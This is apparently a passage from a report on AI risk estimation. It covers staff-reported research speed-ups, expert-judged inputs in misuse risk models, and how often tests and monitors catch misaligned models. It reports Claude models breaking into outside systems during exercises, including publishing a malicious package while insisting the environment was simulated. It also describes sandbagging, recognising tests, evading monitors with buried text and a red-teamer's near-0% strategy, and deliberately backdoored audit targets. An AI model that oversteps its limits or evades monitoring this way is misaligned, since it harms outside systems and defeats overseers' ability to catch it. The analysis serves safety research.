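Outsiders can't easily judge between these explanations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also agreed that AI was speeding up research and that the exact amount was hard to determine. Withholding the evidence is a reasonable trade-off for the company, but it means the published case for the multiplier rests largely on trust in METR.

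METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi, thought after reading the new assessment that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

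*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. In a filing to the US financial regulator the next day, it said it had determined that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's direction. The second is a forecast, so no measurement of current models could have settled it.

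### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A one-time doubling in the pace of AI progress is less alarming than a pace that keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues calculated when progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips. By their figures, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year. For progress to keep accelerating, a 6.5-point rise must therefore multiply research effort by more than 2.7, or about 15% per point.

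They then compared this with what staff had reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any speed-up from AI. If the later fourfold speed-up is right, each point added about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. The 9% is also high because it assumes that research speeds up as much as staff do. If labour is a third of research effort, each point would add about 3%.

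But they also expected a rising trend, which an average over 16 points can hide. In the autumn, staff reported a multiplier of 12 to METR, about double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the two models are less than about five points apart on the index, the latest increase exceeded 15% per point on the staff's own estimates. With labour at a third, the models would have to be less than two points apart. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks significant enough to prevent further progress, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them.

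### What staff estimates can support

A multiplier of 12 is a strong claim because, by Amdahl's law, it requires that at most about 8% of a person's original work still takes as long as before. Some programmers may have reached that point, but meetings, reading and waiting for experiments could easily take up more than 8% of a researcher's time. METR collected the figure through informal polls and interviews, and those who used the strongest model may also have been the most enthusiastic.

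Low estimates can be useful in a safety case. If people tend to overestimate their speed-up, as they did in 2025, a staff estimate of 1.3 is conservative, and the company is unlikely to have doubled its pace through their work. This argument fails if AI agents do a lot of research without people, because staff may not count it. It also fails for a company whose staff report a multiplier of 12. That company would have to show that bottlenecks reduce the multiplier to less than 2, and the evidence about bottlenecks is much too weak for that.

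Dividing the reported multiplier by 1.5, the factor by which METR's programmers overestimated their own speed-up, would base a new default on a result from 16 people using early-2025 tools. A reported multiplier of 12 would still be 8 after this adjustment.

Repeated surveys are better evidence of direction. If the same people answer the same question every few months and their answers keep doubling, something has probably changed, even if every answer is too high. A company could agree in advance that such a rise would trigger a closer investigation. Cunningham and colleagues suggest examining spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers, and running trials that randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power. A simpler version would ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. Their answers would still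 be opinions, but they would address the weight of labour, which determined whether a multiplier of 12 reached the twofold threshold.

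## Expert-judged inputs in models of AI misuse

A developer that wants a yearly risk figure for AI misuse has to ask specialists to estimate how many people will try to misuse a model next year, how long they will persist and how much damage a success will do. Nobody can report these numbers from experience, the way employees of an AI company can report how fast they seem to be working. Two models published in 2025 show how such estimates are turned into a result. One is a template for arguing that a company's safeguards work, and the other quantifies the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack.

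### A safety case for safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical assistant that could help with a dangerous task if it had no safeguards. The developer has to show that its safeguards, such as training the assistant to refuse, filtering requests and banning accounts, keep the added risk below a threshold. The case covers novices who work alone with less than $30,000, and it counts only attempts that take more than two weeks. As in Anterola and colleagues' formula, the expected yearly harm is the number of attempts multiplied by their average chance of success and the harm per success.

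The chance of success depends on how long an attacker keeps going. Experts estimate how much time attackers are willing to spend. They also estimate how the chance of success grows with time, both for people without the assistant and for people with an unsafeguarded version of it. Safeguards slow attackers down, so

chance with safeguards after t + E days = chance without safeguards after t days

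where E is the extra time it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer calculates the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the expected harm with no assistant. Clymer and colleagues call this difference the uplift, so in their model uplift is an amount of harm, not a multiple.

Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers make 10 attempts a year and each success does $1 billion of damage. Half the attackers give up after 60 days and half after 180. The safeguards triple the time everything takes, so an attacker gets only as far in 60 days as they would in 20 with an unsafeguarded assistant.

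| Time the attacker will spend | No assistant | Unsafeguarded assistant | Safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 180 days | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| Average chance of success | 0.3% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Expected yearly harm | $30 million | $250 million | $60 million |

The safeguarded assistant adds $30 million a year to the expected harm, against $220 million for the unsafeguarded one.

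The developer can measure the delay by hiring a red team, people whose job is to get past the safeguards, and giving them harmful requests that specialists have drawn up. For each member, it records the number of requests the assistant has fulfilled over time, then combines and extrapolates these curves. The red team should be more skilled than the novices it stands in for, have at least the same resources and own no shares in the company. Members can start with the requests they find easiest, which real attackers could not do. Testing continues after release because many more people can then look for weaknesses.

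Most of the other inputs come from judgement:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Red-team measurements, extrapolated |
| Time lost to account bans | Separate red-team measurements, with expert adjustments |
| Success with an unsafeguarded assistant | Expert judgement, informed by capability tests |
| Requests an attacker makes per day | Expert judgement, informed by capability tests |
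| Success without the assistant | Expert judgement |
| Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| Time attackers are willing to spend | Expert judgement |
| Harm per success | Expert judgement |
| Time the developer needs to fix failing safeguards | Placeholder of one month |
| Acceptable added risk | Placeholder, the letter T |

The judged inputs can easily affect the result more than the measured ones. If the threshold for added harm is $50 million, the assistant in the example passes if experts estimate 10 attempts a year and fails if they estimate 20, even though the red team's results are the same.

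Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but say that all of them can be made conservative. Rounding every number up would not achieve this, because uplift is a difference, so overstating what attackers can do without the assistant makes the assistant look safer. In the example, doubling the success rates in the "no assistant" column would reduce the uplift to zero. The paper recommends using an upper bound for the number of requests per day, but if the success curves are held fixed, more requests mean more time lost to the safeguards, and so a lower estimate of risk.

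The model also fixes the number of attempts, which assumes that nobody tries because of the assistant. Suppose the assistant doubles the attempts from 10 to 20, and expected harm rises by $90 million, from $30 million to $120 million. The formula gives an increase of only $60 million for 20 attempts, because it assumes that all 20 people would have tried without the assistant. An expert would have to enter 30 attempts to get the full $90 million.

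The safety case cites "expert assessment" as evidence for its claim that experts estimated the inputs conservatively. A second panel might catch a careless estimate by the first, but not a mistake that most specialists share. The paper calls the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" that is still generally better than no model, and warns that overly cautious evaluations could burden companies with false alarms.

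### Nine kinds of cyberattack

The non-profit SaferAI has tried to supply such numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, applies it to cyberattacks.

The team first chose nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack. They range from amateurs who divert invoice payments to a state's best hackers who steal weapons designs. The expected yearly damage in each scenario is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

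They then divided the chance of success into stages, using a standard catalogue of 14 goals that attackers pursue during a break-in. Each stage's probability applies only to attackers who have passed the previous one, so the team can multiply the probabilities. Smaller stages are easier to compare with a test of AI ability, but Murray and colleagues concede that dividing too finely can make the result worse. Experts can estimate a broad outcome from experience of how it usually turns out, whereas a detailed list of steps will omit some of the ways an attack could work. Experts may also picture different attacks when estimating separate steps, so the combined figure may not describe any attack they had in mind.

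The team next estimated a baseline without AI, taking most of the figures from statistics and case studies of a period when few attackers used AI. These records are patchy because attackers seldom publicise failures and victims often keep quiet, so the baseline also relies on judgement. Specialists reviewed the figures. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the team gave one of them 12 probabilities, having falsified three of them and their explanations. He objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring about obvious errors, but the cyber report acknowledges that a reviewer who starts from somebody else's number may still stay too close to it.

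To estimate the effect of AI, the team used two benchmarks to represent a model's ability. Cybench consists of 40 hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench uses real software flaws. To convert benchmark scores into probabilities, the team showed the experts five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For every stage, the experts estimated how likely the attacker would be to succeed if a given task were the hardest the AI could solve.

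Nobody has data on the link between the two, so it is entirely a judgement, and for some stages the inference is weak. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, and a score on programming problems is little evidence of it. Yet AI of late 2025 increased the risk most in the invoice fraud scenario, partly because AI can write convincing personal emails.

The report gives results for two levels of AI: the best systems of October 2025, and hypothetical systems that can solve every task in both benchmarks. Expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios at the first level, and it rose further at the second. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

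### Monte Carlo simulation

SaferAI's inputs are ranges, which are difficult to multiply by hand, so its model uses Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value at random from each range, multiplies the values and records the result. After many thousands of draws, the analyst calculates the average, the median and the range that contains 90% of the results.

The scenario that SaferAI's experts worked on was ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. The attackers are groups of about ten people with around $1 million, and the victims are companies with 75 to 250 employees. An invented model of the same form could have these inputs:

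| Input (invented) | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 100 | 50 to 200 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 10 to 40 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 2.5% to 10% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $50,000 to $5 million |
| **Result: yearly damage** | **$50 million** | **$3.7 million to $670 million** |

These figures assume that the inputs are independent and lognormal, like the nuclear engineers' failure rates. The average yearly damage is $174 million, more than three times the median, because a few draws produce enormous losses. SaferAI's human experts produced a similarly lopsided result, with an average higher than at least three-quarters of the draws. A decision based on expected damage therefore depends heavily on the extreme values, which experts know least about.

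More draws make the calculation more precise, but they don't correct errors in the inputs. In the invented model, 10,000 draws would usually give an average within about $11 million of the exact answer, and a million draws within about $1 million. If the experts' estimate of damage per attack was three times too high throughout its range, the true average is $58 million, but running more draws would still give about $174 million. A reader who sees a smooth curve from a million draws may think it reflects a million observations, when it is based entirely on four guesses and their ranges.

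The shape of the ranges is also an assumption. SaferAI used distributions with fixed upper limits, which rule out impossible values such as a probability above 1. But the limits also prevent the simulation from drawing any damage value above the chosen maximum. Murray and colleagues say their method probably understates the total risk where rare disasters cause much of the harm, and recommend modelling those disasters separately.

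Murray and colleagues handled one kind of dependence sensibly. Each draw in the simulation takes all its inputs from one randomly chosen expert, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together. But the simulation does not allow for more criminals joining in when attacks become more likely to succeed. It also assumes that the benchmark scores are right. If testers failed to elicit a system's full ability, the estimated risk would be too low in every scenario, and Murray and colleagues expect that uncertainty about this would outweigh any other input.

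Other omissions raise the estimated risk. The cyber models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, as if the company's safeguards did nothing, and that defenders do not improve. The total therefore combines cautious and optimistic assumptions, and the simulation does not show which have the larger effect.

Clymer and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how quickly a developer must react if its safeguards suddenly stop working. The simulation starts misuse attempts at random times, removes the safeguards at a chosen moment and tracks the risk afterwards. With the example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a developer that reacts within one month would be in time. But the three months depend on those settings, and the paper describes the one month as an "arbitrary stand-in". The simulation is more useful for estimating how fast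 a developer must respond than for showing that any particular company is fast enough.

### Asking the experts

SaferAI obtained its human estimates through a version of the Delphi procedure. Each expert first answers alone, so that nobody just follows the most senior person. The group then discusses the answers and the reasons for them, and each expert privately revises their own before the organisers combine the results. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. For the ransomware scenario, each had to make 50 estimates per round, covering ten inputs at five levels of AI ability.

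For every estimate, the experts gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lay between the two limits. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence, because people asked for a 90% range tend to give one that is too narrow. If an expert instead says she is 60% sure the answer is between 2% and 10%, the organisers can fit a distribution that leaves 40% of the probability outside those limits, though they still have to trust that her 60% is accurate.

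Calibration questions test how far an expert's stated ranges can be trusted. The organisers ask for ranges on questions whose answers they already know, then count how many ranges contain the true answer. An expert with well-calibrated 90% ranges will miss four or more questions out of ten only about 1% of the time, so a poor score on even a short test is evidence of poor calibration. SaferAI gave its experts simple exercises of this kind and brought in experienced forecasters to challenge their reasoning. It then gave all nine experts equal weight. Good calibration on questions with known answers doesn't guarantee good calibration on the effects of AI systems that don't exist yet, but a bad score would be a reason for caution.

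Ranges that are too narrow can greatly distort a model's result. Suppose the 90% ranges in the invented ransomware model contain the truth only 70% of the time. Widening them to correct for this, without changing the middle estimates, stretches the result to between $0.8 million and $3.1 billion and raises the average from $174 million to about $1.2 billion. Reviewers also found that WASH-1400's ranges were too narrow, and the forecasts for METR's 2025 programming trial showed that specialists' best guesses about AI can be far off too.

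No one can yet check the estimates of SaferAI's experts against the true values, so Murray and colleagues looked for a sign of good judgement in the answers. An expert who disagrees with the others should be less certain, and so give wider ranges. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group average. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts apparently adjusted for disagreement and others hardly did. These correlations are weak evidence about accuracy, because a lone dissenter can be right when the rest of the group is wrong.

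One expert's estimate with AI was three times lower than the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. With only nine experts, one such answer can noticeably shift an average. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a number of attackers has no such limit.

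### Language models as stand-ins

Each expert worked part-time for weeks to make fifty estimates per round for one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make the estimates while imitating five imaginary specialists described to it. One human expert then checked all of these estimates for implausible values.

In the team's comparison on the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70% lower, their product would be 37 times lower. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated one.

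Close agreement on the probabilities therefore gives little support to the totals for the other eight scenarios, which are too low if the same bias applies to them. Agreement can also depend on which people the team asks. In an earlier test, the language model's estimates closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts, a result that reflects the differences between the groups as much as it reflects the language model.

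The simulated experts' estimates also implied, strangely, that AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce the expected damage in two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. This was because the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and because it often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Narrowing a lopsided range lowers its average even if the best guess stays the same. In the invented ransomware model, cutting the range for damage per attack from a factor of 10 either way to a factor of 3 would more than halve the average, from $1.33 million to about $625,000, while the middle estimate stayed at $500,000. Part of the apparent benefit of AI could thus come from the way the language model's ranges represent uncertainty.

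Repeating the questions cannot fix this. Five personas imitated by one language model share its training and tendencies, and their estimates varied less than those of the nine people. A second round, meant to help human experts learn from each other, did not noticeably improve the simulated estimates. The language model also sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though it was told that this AI could solve all the easier ones too.

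### The case for writing guesses down

Murray and colleagues accept that their estimates are very uncertain, but argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree, which a general verdict does not. If a company says that 100 groups make 20 attempts each, someone who tracks such groups can object that there are 300. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue on similar grounds that risk models should supply evidence to safety cases, using structured expert judgement and stating uncertainty openly.

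A good reason to publish the inputs is that readers can find mistakes in a written model that nobody would notice in a verbal one. For example, Clymer and colleagues' paper prints a formula for the risk with no assistant that contains the success curve for the unsafeguarded assistant. This must be a slip, because it would give a safeguarded assistant negative uplift, and readers can correct it from the definitions.

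Writing down each input shows where experts disagree, but this is a better argument for publishing the inputs than for publishing the total. Experts could agree on every input and still reject the total because they think the model leaves out something important, such as defenders spending more once losses rise. Asking them directly for the yearly damage would let them allow for such effects, though it would be harder to see why they disagreed. Asking for both would show whether experts believe the figure produced by multiplying the inputs. Settling a disagreement about an input also takes evidence. If one specialist says 100 groups and another says 300, writing the numbers down doesn't show who is right. Measuring a single input may not help much either, since SaferAI found that all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty.

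Written estimates can at least be publicly shown to be wrong. Murray and colleagues plan to register predictions before trials that compare attackers with and without AI. They also cite a forecast from one of their ransomware models that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each group of attackers will carry out many more attacks that both steal and lock a victim's data. The increase should be large enough for security companies to notice, so the model needs revising if they don't see one. An increase would be harder to interpret, because AI ability and criminal activity are both changing quickly and attacks could have risen for another reason.

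## The assumed chance that a test detects a dangerous model

Analysts can model misuse using records of past attacks, but they have far fewer cases of misalignment, where an AI model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Companies instead test each new model for signs of misalignment, and a safety case may cite tests that found none. The strength of this evidence depends on how often those tests would catch a misaligned model, and this detection rate is usually an assumption.

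### What a clean result is worth

If 500 of 10,000 models (5%) have a hidden problem, a test with a 90% detection rate misses 50 of them. If the test also raises a false alarm on 5% of the 9,500 sound models, it passes the other 9,025. In total, 9,075 models pass, including the 50 with the problem, so a model that passes has about a 0.6% chance of having it.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any starting figures. If p is the chance of a problem before the test, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

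chance of a problem after a clean result = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The top of the fraction is the chance that the model has the problem and the test misses it. The bottom adds the chance that the model is sound and passes. With p and f both at 5%, the results are:

| Detection rate | Chance of a problem after a clean result | How much likelier a sound model is to pass than a flawed one |
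|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% | 9.5 times |
| 50% | 2.7% | 1.9 times |
| 10% | 4.7% | 1.06 times |

At a detection rate of 10%, the developer learns very little from a clean result. At 5%, flawed and sound models pass equally often, so a clean result provides no evidence either way. Below 5%, a clean result is weak evidence that the model is flawed. Detection rates could be this low if misaligned models recognise tests and behave better in them than sound models do.

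The false-alarm rate has little effect on the value of a clean result. If it rises from 5% to 20%, the 0.6% in the first row becomes 0.7%. It matters much more when the test flags a model. At a 5% rate, about half of the flagged models have the problem, but at 20% only a fifth do, and staff may start to dismiss the warnings.

The starting chance that the model is dangerous matters as much as the detection rate. A developer that starts at 20% ends up at 2.6% after its model passes the 90% test. A developer that starts at 5% ends up at about the same figure with the 50% test. Nobody has measured the starting chance for a frontier model either.

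Running more tests helps only if they miss misaligned models for different reasons. Suppose half of all misaligned models can recognise every test and behave well in it, while each test catches 90% of the rest. One test catches 45% of misaligned models. Ten tests catch nearly 50%, and adding more cannot raise the figure above 50%. Even if these tests never raised a false alarm, a developer that initially put the chance that its model is misaligned at 5% could not get that estimate below about 2.6%, however many tests the model passed.

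### Anthropic's judgement about Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected customers access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it was already using heavily for its own research. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the overall risk from misalignment at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company was most worried about coherent misalignment, where the model behaves like a single agent with consistent bad aims in most of what it does. It contrasted this with context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular and perhaps rare situations.

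Anthropic found no sign of coherent bad aims. It reasoned that the model either had no unknown dangerous tendencies, or had some that it hid or that appeared in situations the tests did not cover. It thought hiding was unlikely because the model was bad at keeping secrets. Anthropic was "moderately confident" that its assessment would have caught a coherently misaligned model.

Several tests measured how well Mythos Preview can keep secrets. In one, another model questioned it over a long conversation to get a password, and neither Mythos Preview nor any other recent Claude model could reliably keep the password secret. In another, SHADE-Arena, a model has to carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, up from roughly zero for earlier models. When testers told it to act only if it was confident, it attempted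 only one of the tasks but went undetected about 35% of the time. Anthropic thought this might be a coincidence, because the same instruction lowered the success rate on a similar test. The 35% figure is still the more worrying one, because a model with real secrets could also choose when to act.

These tests are vulnerable to the deception they are supposed to rule out, because a model that wanted to hide its aims would have a reason to look bad at hiding things. Anthropic admits that it can't exclude deliberate underperformance, partly because it did not fine-tune the model on these tasks, which is the best way to bring out ability that a model hasn't shown. It was also surprised that the older Opus 4.6 did better on two of the tests. It still considered deliberate underperformance unlikely, because the model would have had to fake a plausible score without any trace of this in its reasoning.

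Anthropic did not say what probability "moderately confident" stood for. With the same 5% starting chance and 5% false alarm rate, if the test finds nothing, the remaining chance of a problem is 2.2% at a 60% detection rate and 0.6% at a 90% detection rate. Either detection rate could reasonably be described as "moderately confident", so the remaining risk could vary by a factor of about four depending on which one the reader assumes.

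Alexa Pan criticized the same point in a post for Redwood Research on 31 July 2026, objecting that the detection rate lacked experimental support. She agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but on other grounds.

These two positions are compatible. If the starting chance is only 0.5% and the detection rate is 10%, a clean result lowers the chance only to 0.47%. The risk was already below 1% before the test. Other readers have taken a similar view of Anthropic's reports. Anthropic says that its own stress-testing team and METR, which both reviewed its pilot report in 2025, endorsed its assessment of the risk but doubted some of the argument and evidence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi accepted the company's August 2026 claim that unknown, severe and widespread misalignment was very unlikely, but was unimpressed by the arguments for it.

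A low starting chance needs support too. Anthropic relied most on monitoring the model's training data, where it expected the most concerning kinds of misalignment to leave visible signs. It also cited the wide use of its earlier models without any sign of coherent bad aims. This record is evidence only if those models would have shown signs of such aims, and Anthropic argued that they would have because they were also bad at hiding things. The starting chance and the detection rate therefore both depend partly on the assumption that a misaligned model would show signs of it, and if that is wrong, both are too optimistic. Anthropic gave the argument from earlier models less weight than before because Mythos Preview was such a large step up from them.

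Another reason to doubt the assumed detection rate is that models may recognise when they are being tested. When Anthropic suppressed its model's internal signs of knowing that it was in a test, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, but deception and power-seeking hardly changed. Anthropic relied more on records of real use by its staff, where there was no test to recognise. thezvi objects that recognition undermines the tests much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. That case matters most because d is the chance of catching a model that does have the problem, and the behaviour of mostly well-behaved models is weak evidence about d.

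### Exercises with deliberately misaligned models

The direct way to measure a detection rate is to make some models misaligned on purpose and see whether auditors catch them, ideally without telling the auditors which models are which. Anthropic says it has run four such exercises and that its auditing succeeded in all but the latest. These are the results it gives, including the earlier studies it cites:

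| Model | What Anthropic did to it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Trained it to be subtly misaligned and hard to catch | Human investigators found the behaviour and its cause |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Instructed it to show one of ten odd behaviours | An automated auditor found 7 of the 10 |
| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 | Trained them to be subtly misaligned, using variants of its normal process | The auditor rated all four below comparable ordinary models |
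| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Trained them to undermine Anthropic, but not to hide it | A person and an automated auditor found all three and flagged neither of two sound models |
| The latest model | Trained it to put flaws into code, but only after repeated use with the same memory file | The audit missed it |

Three successes in four exercises give a detection rate of 75%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 99%. In the example with a 5% starting chance, a clean result would lower that chance to between less than 0.1% and 4.3%. To show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 90%, auditors would have to catch 29 out of 29 independent models.

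Counting individual models would give a larger sample but not a much better estimate, because the models within a study share a design. They were also mostly easy targets. Haiku 3.5 was the only case where Anthropic worked hard to make the bad behaviour difficult to find. The automated auditor missed three behaviours, including passive sandbagging on research, which can look like ordinary incompetence and which Anthropic considers relevant to its risks. In the Sonnet 4 study, a quick manual check also found concerning behaviour, though less of it, in the ordinary models used for comparison. Anthropic's training of those models explains this, but it also means the study provides little evidence about false alarms.

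Anthropic argues that the latest miss is consistent with its claim, because the claim is about coherent misalignment and this model misbehaved only in a narrow situation that does not arise in the company's current work. It adds that its monitoring would have caught both the bad code and the training data that caused it. This is a fair reply about that model, but it also means that a safety case should not use a single detection rate. Suppose the 5% starting chance consists of 1% for coherent misalignment, which auditors catch 90% of the time, and 4% for context-dependent misalignment, which they catch 20% of the time. After a clean result, the chance of coherent misalignment falls to 0.1%, but the chance of context-dependent misalignment is still 3.4%. A developer that applied the 90% rate to both would report a total of 0.6% instead of 3.5%.

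### Monitors and real incidents

Anthropic also runs monitors that read what its models do in internal use, and it has measured these much more thoroughly than its audits. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking them. The main monitor, in the version running at the time of the update, caught the following:

| What the monitor had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Artificial records of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
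| Secret side tasks that Mythos Preview had completed (69 records) | 93% |
| A set of hard cases | 87% |
| The same hard cases buried in long stretches of harmless text | 32% |
| The METR employee's best strategy | About 0% |

Anthropic points out that the long stretches of text are unlike its real setup, where the monitor checks a long session many times. Even so, the detection rate could be close to zero or close to 100%, depending on how the model attacks. To use a single rate in a safety case, a developer has to assume which attack the model would choose. Anthropic assumed that Mythos Preview would not find the monitors' worst weaknesses, since the model did not name them when asked to guess. The assumed detection rate therefore depends partly on the model's ability, which has to be checked again for each new model.

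Anthropic also argued that a model which attacked once would probably attack again, giving the monitors several chances to catch it. It calculated that if the model attacked at random, at the rate most likely to produce exactly one attack, there would still be about a 63% chance that it attacked either never or more than once. But that figure includes a 37% chance that it never attacks. If it does attack, the chance of a second attack is only about 42%. Anthropic would reply that the model can't set its rate so precisely, and the company's tests support this. A higher attack rate makes the model easier to catch. A lower rate makes it more likely that a model which attacks will do so only once, but also more likely that it never attacks.

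Several attempts also do little to raise the chance of detection if the monitor misses them all for the same reason. If the monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each of five attacks, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one. It has almost no chance of catching any if all five use the METR employee's best strategy.

Real failures give another kind of evidence. Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It kept asserting that everything was simulated, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic concluded that the problems included recklessness and a bias towards interpreting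 evidence in whichever way let the model continue. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both, but its audits before release had not shown that they could be this severe.

These misses don't refute the April claim about Mythos Preview, because the models were pursuing their assigned task and Anthropic found no hidden goals or attempts to evade oversight. But the incidents show that auditors can know about a tendency and still badly underestimate it. Anthropic had never tested models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It says that designing tests that represent real use is an open research problem.

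It also checked whether newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. Monitors that read the model's reasoning caught two, but missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they accepted its reasoning that the environment was simulated. The model and the monitors failed for the same reason, so treating their failures as independent would give the wrong combined detection rate.

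Anthropic's first search for such incidents missed one of the four now known. It covered about 141,000 records and found three. Staff came across the fourth in August while gathering material for METR, in a set of records that the search had missed. A much wider search, starting from 481 million records, found the same four and nothing else as serious. thezvi had already pointed out that Anthropic had not noticed any incidents until a similar case at OpenAI prompted it to look, and he took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's assurance that it would notice a misbehaving model.

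Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its risk report of 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By thezvi's account, Anthropic thought its individual claims supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain, and he agreed with that choice. The higher rating is a sort of safety margin for errors in the argument, expressed in words instead of numbers.

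### How strongly a failed test supports a claim of inability

Google DeepMind has tried a different argument that doesn't depend on whether a model has bad aims. It argued in a 2025 safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims of its own. According to DeepMind, a model would need both a very skilled human's ability to act unnoticed and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Gemini did badly in tests of both, so DeepMind concluded that it lacked at least one.

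Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months examining this argument. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed. For each claim, they asked whether the test results were more to be expected if the claim was true than if it was false. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, often on a logarithmic scale:

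strength of confirmation = log₁₀ [chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false]

A score of 0 means the result is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, and a score of 1 means it is ten times as likely if the claim is true. The score does not depend on the starting chance, so two people who disagree about how dangerous the model is can still agree on what the test adds. The last column of the first table in this section gives the same ratio for clean tests, and its three entries are 0.98, 0.28 and 0.02 on the logarithmic scale.

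The score depends heavily on how the claim is worded. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model that can't act unnoticed fails DeepMind's tests 95% of the time, while a model that can do these particular tasks fails them only 5% of the time. For the claim that Gemini can't do the tasks, its failure then gives a ratio of 19, or a score of 1.3. But a model that can act unnoticed in real use might still fail the tests 40% of the time, because they don't resemble real work closely enough or because the model holds back. For the claim that Gemini can't act unnoticed in real use, the ratio is then only 2.4 and the score 0.4. Someone who was 80% sure of each claim beforehand would become 99% sure of the first and 90% sure of the second.

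The reviewers came to a similar verdict without the numbers. They judged that the results moderately confirmed the narrow claims that Gemini did not reliably show these abilities in DeepMind's tests, but only weakly confirmed the stronger claims about real use that the safety case needs. They considered how well the tests represented each ability, how clearly Gemini had failed them, and how far the failures carried over to real work. They also noted that DeepMind had not ruled out that Gemini was underperforming on purpose.

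They decided against publishing scores because the chances behind them are highly subjective and the tests overlap, so the same evidence might be counted twice. In addition, the main dispute was about whether the tests measured the right thing, which more careful arithmetic can't settle. The two people who weighed the evidence thought the exercise had made them examine it properly, but they did not find the results directly useful.

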